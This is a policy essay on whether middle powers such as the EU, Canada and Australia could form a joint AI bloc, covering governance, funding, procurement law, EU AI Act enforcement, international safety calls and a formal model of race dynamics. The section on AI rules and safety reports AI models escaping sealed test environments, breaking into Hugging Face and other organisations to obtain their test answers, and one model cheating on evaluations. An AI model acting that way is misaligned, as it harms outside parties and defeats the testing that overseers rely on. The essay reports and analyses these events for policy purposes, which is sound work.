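This model is the quickest to start, because lawyers can register a company in weeks. Raising $125 billion a year would take much longer, since parliaments would have to approve the money. Leicht gives full members voting rights but doesn't say what they would vote on or who could dismiss the founders. If France wanted to release a model and Canada thought it too dangerous, two czars could report the disagreement but not settle it.

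The political board in the Joint Undertaking blueprint could fill that gap. It would appoint and dismiss the laboratory's head, approve the budget and decide whether to release dangerous models. The head would make all technical decisions and have the authority over contractors that the Europa rocket's secretariat lacked. The members could found a company with such a board by treaty, and no member could then change its rules alone.

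### Votes, shares and sites

The main argument against giving every member a veto is that proposals become less likely to pass as the bloc grows. Suppose each member independently supports a proposal nine times out of ten. If all *n* members must agree, it passes with probability 0.9*ⁿ*, which is 73 per cent for three members, 39 per cent for nine and 6 per cent for 27. If two thirds are enough, it passes 97 per cent of the time with three members and 99 per cent with nine.

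Governments don't vote independently, and a veto often leads to a compromise instead of a deadlock. Urenco's three governments have worked under a unanimity rule for decades. But compromises take months, and that delay matters more for an AI model than for a centrifuge. A bloc could require unanimity only for changes to its purpose or a sale to an outside power.

Deciding how to admit new members is harder. CERN requires a unanimous vote, but in an AI bloc that rule would let the only member with data centres keep out another country that could host them. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that big decisions, including those on expansion, need a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. This would stop newcomers from outvoting the founders and, if there were enough founders, would not give any one of them a veto.

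Votes could be weighted by financial contribution or split equally among members. In a bloc of the EU, Canada and Australia that shared costs by GDP, the EU would pay about five sixths. If votes were weighted the same way, the EU could decide everything alone. If each member had one vote, Canada and Australia could outvote the EU, even though it paid five times as much as the two of them combined. Requiring approval from at least two members that together contribute three quarters of the money would avoid both results, because no decision could pass without the EU and at least one partner.

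EuroHPC JU gives small contributors less say. The EU holds half the votes on the governing board and the participating states divide the other half, so nothing passes without the Commission. This suits a programme that the EU largely funds, but Canada would expect more say if it were asked for $11 billion a year.

A bloc would be easier to start with a few founders than with many. The blueprint's list of natural founders has more than 30 states, because it includes the EU and its closest neighbours as well as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Airbus began with two governments and added Spain in 1971. Britain's national manufacturer returned in 1979 with a 20 per cent share. Gaia-X soon had hundreds of members, including the companies it was meant to reduce reliance on. A bloc could follow Airbus and, as Leicht suggests, charge later entrants more for a share to encourage states to join early.

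The two proposals also disagree about where people should work. The Centre for Future Generations wants one central facility for sensitive work, with other programmes and computing centres spread across the members. Leicht would divide the laboratory among several cities, to attract researchers who won't move and to avoid depending on one government. A central site is easier to guard and makes it easier for the people training a model to talk to one another. But copies of the model, reserve chips and a second team able to continue the work should be elsewhere, in case the host country stops sharing.

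### Governments as guaranteed customers

The shared developer could borrow against multi-year purchase contracts with members. At 5 per cent interest, purchases of $10 billion a year for ten years are worth about $77 billion today. But AI chips last about four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and lenders might not count on income beyond that. Four years of purchases are worth about $35 billion, or 7 per cent of Leicht's total, before the cost of serving customers. The contracts would therefore supplement public funding but couldn't replace it.

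Government contracts for the shared model might help keep members in the bloc. A tax office that had built its systems around the model would have its own reasons to oppose leaving, and the contracts could include a penalty for early exit. But officials might have to use a poor product. Leicht thinks the bloc might also have to push private companies to choose its models over better-known American ones, which he concedes would be disastrous if the bloc's models were second-rate.

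Trade law limits such promises. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia all belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, and so does the United States. The agreement bars governments from favouring their own suppliers over those of another party in the contracts it covers. It has a national-security exception, but that would fit purchases by a cybersecurity agency much better than purchases by a tax office.

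EU law also lets public authorities give a contract without competition to a body they jointly control, if it does more than 80 per cent of its work for them and, in general, has no private shareholders. A laboratory wholly owned by governments could meet these conditions, but generally not if it took money from Nvidia or sold shares to the public, as Leicht hopes it eventually would. The members would also have to make sure that the exemption covered authorities outside the EU.

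The safest approach may be to specify what the service must do. A tender could require any bidder to keep its model running for two years after a foreign government orders it to stop, for example by leaving the weights with a custodian in the buyer's country. American companies could bid on the same terms. The US government might still call the condition disguised discrimination, but the buyer could cite June 2026 as evidence that the risk is real.

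Subsidies can also lead to trade disputes. The United States began a WTO case over government loans to Airbus in 2004, and in 2019 it won the right to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European trade a year. The EU won a similar but smaller award over American support for Boeing. A case that takes fifteen years is too slow to stop an AI project, so the members should worry more about the tariffs Washington could impose without waiting for a judgment.

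### Who would stay with Washington?

Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would commit, partly because they need American security guarantees. Japan hosts more than 50,000 American troops and South Korea more than 25,000.

Australia is also a doubtful founder, although Leicht includes it, because its government would have almost as much to lose as Britain's. Australia expects to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s under the AUKUS agreement, and it has signed both of Washington's main agreements on AI supply chains.

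Poland and the Baltic states rely on American forces to deter Russia, so some EU members would be reluctant to act independently. If the EU joined as a single member, it would have to persuade them before the bloc could vote. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States and shares air defence with it. But relations have worsened enough that Canada is looking for other partners, and it has been involved in most of the recent institution-building.

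### Canada, Germany and the October summit

The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) announced a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance on 8 December 2025. Canada and the EU held the first meeting of their Digital Partnership Council the same day, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Both arrangements gave ministers a regular way to work together, but a ministerial statement doesn't oblige either country to supply the other with anything.

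Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 put more money behind the policy, but for domestic use. It announced a C$500 million fund to lend to or buy shares in promising Canadian AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*. The government is also paying C$890 million for a public AI supercomputer and will choose in early 2027 which organisation builds it. Partner countries get no automatic right to use the fund or the supercomputer.

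At the Canada–EU summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026, the leaders went further and launched an Alliance for the Future to create "a common prosperity and economic security space" (European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026)). Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (2026) reports that they agreed to deepen cooperation on cloud services, computing capacity, data and AI models, and to explore stockpiling strategic materials. A stockpile could matter in a dispute with Beijing, but so far they have agreed only to explore the idea.

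The most concrete result for AI was Canada joining EuroHPC JU as its 39th participating state. Canadians can now use European computing resources and join European research projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Germany's Jupiter supercomputer ranks fifth in the world, while Canada's best ranks 95th, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Canadians will also be able to use the planned AI gigafactories once they open. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, is open to connecting the new Canadian machine to the network.

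Canada's researchers and companies have to apply for this computing time, so membership does not guarantee them access or reserve capacity for a Canadian hospital in a crisis. Canada contributes indirectly, through the €99.3 million it is paying over four years to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. According to Clubic, Leicht told Politico that pooling compute was one of the most obvious ways for middle powers to cooperate soon, but that Canada and Europe would still depend on the United States.

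The summit also showed that the governments remain cautious. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had suggested associate EU membership for Canada, but the final statement didn't mention it. Anews reported that Germany led the resistance. The leaders promised instead to define an "ever-closer association" by their 2027 summit (The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*).

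### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The nearest thing to a shared developer is a private merger. In April 2026, the Toronto AI company Cohere agreed to acquire Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, with support from the Canadian and German governments. The companies signed the merger agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). In late October the merger was in its final stages, and Cohere was raising up to C$7 billion from investors led by Schwarz Group, a German retailer and major shareholder in Aleph Alpha (BetaKit, *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*).

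The Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion of this in Cohere in stages, or about €1 billion, which is ten times its four-year payment to Horizon Europe. The investment values Cohere at C$35.7 billion, as AFP reports in Boursorama's *IA* (2026), so the full amount would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company. Solomon told BetaKit that it would give Canadians "a seat at the table". Because this share is so small, Ottawa's influence will depend mostly on the conditions it attached to the money.

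Under those conditions, Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). At Leicht's prices, C$1.7 billion would cover the purchase and installation of about 12,000 chips.

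The conditions protect Canada's interests, and Germany would need conditions of its own. A company incorporated in Canada has to obey Canadian export controls, so a German hospital using its models would depend on the Canadian government much as it depended on the US government in June. Canada is unlikely to cut Germany off, and the companies could remove most of the risk by keeping working copies of the models in Germany, where Schwarz Group owns a cloud business.

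Cohere's other investors include Nvidia and a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Nvidia is also the obvious supplier for the new computing infrastructure, so it may recover part of its investment through chip orders. The early Airbus partners had a similar conflict of interest. The whole C$7 billion is about 1 per cent of what Leicht thinks a frontier project would cost.

Project Tapestry is an initiative of the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to bring companies, universities and other organisations together to work on open AI. Like Gaia-X, the project can organise technical work, but it can't commit a government's money or stop a government from restricting exports. A bloc could use any open models and tools the project publishes, as anyone else could.

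| Existing effort | Shared assets | Binding rules | Money | One responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada–Germany Digital Alliance | None held jointly | No, a ministerial statement | National budgets | No |
| Canada's June 2026 strategy | No, national only | On the companies it funds | C$500m growth fund | Yes, but Canadian |
| Canada–EU Alliance for the Future | Planned cooperation | Mostly political promises | No common AI fund announced | No |
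| EuroHPC JU, with Canada | Supercomputers | Yes, under EU law | €8.2bn budget | Yes, for computing |
| Cohere–Aleph Alpha | Models, staff and customers | Company law and Canada's investment terms | Up to C$7bn, mostly private | Yes, a private company |

Legally, EuroHPC JU comes closest to a bloc, because it has shared computers, a budget and a board that can make binding decisions. But its job is to buy computers and allocate time on them, and nobody there is responsible for training a competitive model. Cohere and Aleph Alpha will have that responsibility once they merge, but they answer to private shareholders and have promised more to Canada than to Europe.

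The governments could connect the two without building a new laboratory. EuroHPC JU could reserve computing time for a joint model, and in return the developer could place working copies in both Canada and the EU. European state-aid and procurement rules would probably require a competition for the developer's role, which Mistral might win. At best, the project would follow closely behind the leading developers, but it would have an owner, a budget and customers on two continents. Canada and the EU could add a mutual access guarantee when they define their association in 2027.

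## Would an independent bloc have a say in AI rules, and would it make AI safer?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for their skill at attacking computers escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the models did this to get the answers to their own test. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that should have been sealed off. A bloc with its own chips, models and access guarantee would have been just as exposed to these accidents, because they happened at developers it doesn't control.

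A government can influence a foreign developer by controlling a market the developer wants to sell in, or by testing models so well that the developer wants the results. It can also build its own capability, which foreign governments and companies have to take into account. The EU has the most market power of any middle power, and Britain has the best-known testing institute.

### What has the EU's market power achieved?

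The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever they built it. Developers of the most capable models must have outside experts test them, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce these duties. A developer with inadequate safeguards can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

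Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal questions that the office sent developers in late August. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

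In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the Commission had opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, was more cautious when she spoke to journalists in Lisbon the next month. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies had answered the August questions, and that on 6 November the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe. She said formal investigations were possible later. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although the Act requires developers to report them.

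Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts rejected that reading, the EU would have no power over the stage at which the July accidents happened.

The AI Office has mainly obtained information so far. That is a modest result, but the EU can demand this information by law, while most other middle powers have to ask for it.

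### Twenty jurisdictions, few binding duties

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. It covers provisions in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

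The prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so regulators usually have to wait until someone causes harm. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI. A banking supervisor, for example, can question a bank about the model it uses but can't question the company that trained it.

Counting provisions gives a sentence in a strategy paper the same weight as a detailed statute, so the percentages don't show which countries are strict. The lack of binding duties on developers is a firmer finding because the researchers deliberately recorded what was missing and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

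Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht doubts such duties are worth pursuing. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also thinks no international agreement will bind an American government that is determined to keep control of its AI industry. He would have middle powers regulate how people use AI within their own borders. The companies did answer the AI Office's questions in its first months, which is slight evidence against his view, but a large fine would be a much harder test.

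Even a rule that developers obey in Europe may not change the models they sell elsewhere. Under European privacy law, many companies rebuilt their data systems and had no reason to keep a laxer version for other markets. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe at little cost. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, apply to the model itself, and training a separate European version would be expensive. If developers therefore train only one version, to the European standard, Canadians and Japanese benefit too.

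Dependence also weakens a regulator. The Commission can ultimately order a model off the European market, but European hospitals and cybersecurity agencies would then lose access to it, much as they lost Fable 5 in June. A developer that knows this may doubt that the Commission would give the order. Stored models and reserve chips, which would prepare a bloc for a cut-off, would also make its rules more credible by reducing the harm from enforcing them.

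### What does Britain's testing access depend on?

Britain's AI Security Institute tests some frontier models before release, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards. In July 2026 it recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. After testing Mythos 5, the institute said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A government without such testers would have had to rely on the developer's account.

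The institute can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, because no British law entitles it to access. Developers have good reasons to cooperate, since skilled testers find flaws for free and a favourable result reassures customers. But those reasons are weaker when a company is in a hurry. Anthropic reportedly skipped the institute's test of Mythos 5.1 in September, which broke no British law.

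Access also depends on the US government. The June order covered every foreign national, so the government could shut out British testers even when the developer wanted them to have access. Open-weight models are the exception. The institute could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 at its own pace, but by then anyone else could download the model too.

Chatham House reports that the British government is considering a law to make companies report serious AI incidents. Such a law would help after an accident, but the institute would still need an invitation to test a model beforehand. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing testing methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. If several members of a bloc had competent testers, they could make joint testing a condition of government contracts. Developers would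 find this harder to ignore than a request from one institute, because they would need the testers' approval to sell to a dozen governments.

### The call led by Norway and Finland

On 21 September 2026, after the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories ask for three things:

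1. Companies should have their models tested before deployment, with independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

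Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a call for global AI safeguards. The countries are Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India (The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)).

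Leicht's three likely founders, the EU, Canada and Australia, were all represented among the signatories, while Britain, Japan and South Korea were not. But the call binds nobody. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency, no compulsory testing and no definition of the thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports.

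France organised a follow-up on 9 November. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The developers promised to publish known risks, give qualified independent testers access and build in ways to shut down their models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. The participants would also publish non-sensitive test results in a common repository.

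These promises are more specific than the September requests, and some of the companies that have to carry them out have signed, though Google and Meta have not. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting but did not sign, and said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

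### Will Washington and Beijing settle the rules alone?

In the same week as the Norwegian and Finnish call, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a speech reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to continue the talks in Shenzhen, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

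Incident warnings and testing before release are also two of the main subjects of the September call, but no middle power takes part in this dialogue. The Chinese and American governments could agree on tests that suit their own developers and present them as the world standard. They could also warn each other about an escaped agent without warning the countries it was attacking. According to Punto Informatico, agents that escaped from tests in 2026 attacked European and Australian websites as well as American ones.

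This worry is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. A working emergency line between the two leading AI powers would make everyone a little safer, and nothing announced so far is a binding rule. Other countries can change a bargain between great powers if it needs their signatures. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons then negotiated stronger language on peaceful nuclear energy and a new article on disarmament. They were able to do this because the treaty was pointless unless they joined.

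If all the frontier developers were American or Chinese, governments negotiating an agreement on frontier AI would have less need to include middle powers. Governments that wanted to limit dangerous training would have to include a bloc with its own frontier developer, because otherwise that developer could ignore the limit. Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system similarly got it into a negotiation about military signals. A bloc that controlled scarce inputs, such as ASML's machines, would also have a claim to be included, even if it trained no models. Belfield's proposal to tie chip exports to safety standards relies on this kind of control.

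### Access is not safety

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that buying access to frontier models, even under a secure contract, leaves the most important safety decisions to someone else. Developers largely determine a model's behaviour while training and testing it. They decide whether to reward it for honesty and for admitting uncertainty, and they can reinforce bad behaviour by accident. In June the independent evaluator METR reported that one of the OpenAI models later involved in the Hugging Face attack cheated so much on tests that its abilities couldn't be measured reliably. OpenAI still went on to test the model with its safeguards switched off, in an environment that failed to contain it, and European customers had no say in that decision.

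They want middle powers to train frontier models together, because a partnership could then make these decisions itself and would be less bound by short-term competition between private laboratories. They admit a partnership would not favour safety "by default". A laboratory that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars of public money and was still behind would be under strong pressure to cut corners. It would also have to run its own dangerous tests, with less practice at containing them than OpenAI and Anthropic had in July.

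A larger difficulty is that the bloc's careful training would affect only its own model. Most of the world would still use the models that broke into other companies' systems. The bloc could reduce the overall danger if customers switched to its model, if other developers copied its methods, or if its engineers' experience made its regulators better at judging foreign models. The last seems most likely, since regulators who have never watched a training run have to rely on developers' claims about what is feasible. A competent developer could provide that experience even if it was behind the frontier.

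### Would another developer quicken the race?

The usual objection to a new frontier project is that it would make every developer hurry. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford, put the idea into a simple model in 2013. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with taking risks.
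- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, because precautions slow it down.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, while if *e* is 1, it considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

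If nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included, every team settles on the same level of safety,

*s* = μ / (*ne*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams would each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent. A third team would raise it to 67 per cent. Going from five teams to six would raise it only from 80 to 83 per cent. A bloc would therefore do far more damage as a third competitor to one American and one Chinese project than as one more company in a crowded field. The formula also shows what it would take to cancel the effect. If the sixth team's arrival somehow reduced enmity by a sixth, safety would stay where it was.

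The result changes if everyone can see everyone's capability. Suppose that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, and it prefers to let the leader win as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of up to Δ/*e*. Only the gap between the top two matters, so a bloc in third place or lower would not change the leader's choice, while a bloc that became a close second would force the leader to take more risk. In this version of the model, a fast follower is fairly harmless, and a frontier project that nearly succeeds is the worst case for safety.

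New teams can even improve safety under some assumptions. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low, the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and it can use some of that extra capability for safety.

The model leaves out a lot. It has a single finish line, whereas developers currently release one AI model after another and can learn from their mistakes. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although customers may pay more for an AI model that doesn't break into other companies' computers, and that teams can't negotiate or stop. The model therefore probably overstates the danger of ordinary competition. It fits better if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes decisive, which is also when Leicht thinks a bloc would most need a frontier model.

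### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Some researchers propose that middle powers sign a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. They expect it to threaten human extinction or permanent rule by whoever controls it, and they reject both buying access and joining the race. In their view, a middle power that allies itself with the United States or China is gambling that its ally will keep superintelligence under control and then respect the weaker partner's independence.

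The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population, so that nobody had to confront Washington alone. It would work together with a system for verifying that nobody was carrying out forbidden research. Members would then apply pressure in stages:

1. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them.
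2. If a country crossed agreed red lines in AI research, they would move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

Members would agree on the red lines and penalties in advance and escalate together, so a superpower couldn't easily single one out for retaliation. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow, until even a superpower might prefer to join.

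The thresholds are harder to reach than they look. The EU, Canada and Australia have roughly a fifth of the world's GDP but only about 6 per cent of its people. Even the EU and all the other signatories of the September call have only about 9 per cent of them. The coalition would almost certainly need India, which didn't sign that call.

Enforcement is the main problem, as the plan's supporters partly concede. A superpower that believed superintelligence was close and would bring total victory might accept even complete isolation for a few years. Withholding chipmaking machines, the coalition's strongest measure, would take a year or more to hurt, while members would suffer from their own import restrictions immediately. A European state with no alternative to American models would be choosing to cut off its own tax office and hospitals from them. Invoking the right to self-defence is even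 less convincing, because both superpowers have nuclear weapons and many likely members rely on American ones for protection.

The plan therefore needs much of the independence a bloc would want anyway, especially stored models, domestic compute and a common fund. But it fits badly with a frontier project, because governments racing to catch up with OpenAI would have trouble persuading China that they wanted everyone to stop.

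### Designing a project that doesn't add to the race

A joint project could reduce the number of competitors if it replaced national projects. Canada, France, Japan and South Korea all support their own developers, and merging some of those efforts would leave fewer teams under pressure to show results. If each government funded the joint laboratory while still supporting its own developers, the number of competitors would rise.

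The project's goal matters just as much. The leaders would have little reason to hurry if the developer publicly aimed to stay six months behind them, but more if ministers had promised voters that it would overtake OpenAI by a certain date. Such a promise would also make it hard for the developer's engineers to ask for another month of testing. The board that approves dangerous releases should therefore appoint the safety testers and let them delay a model without the laboratory head's consent.

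Publishing the project's research could make AI safer or intensify the race to build it. Every developer could use better ways to contain agents or detect deception, but more efficient training methods would speed up the leaders too. If frontier weights were released or stolen, every would-be competitor would have the model, so the bloc should treat weak security at any of its sites as a risk that could intensify the race.

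The bloc could also promise in advance to stop under certain conditions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building human-level AI before it did. That promise is untested. A treaty could include a firmer one, under which the bloc would halt training above an agreed capability threshold as soon as the American and Chinese developers accepted the same limit and inspectors could check it. Those developers would have more reason to accept if the bloc were near the frontier, since they would gain little from stopping a distant follower.
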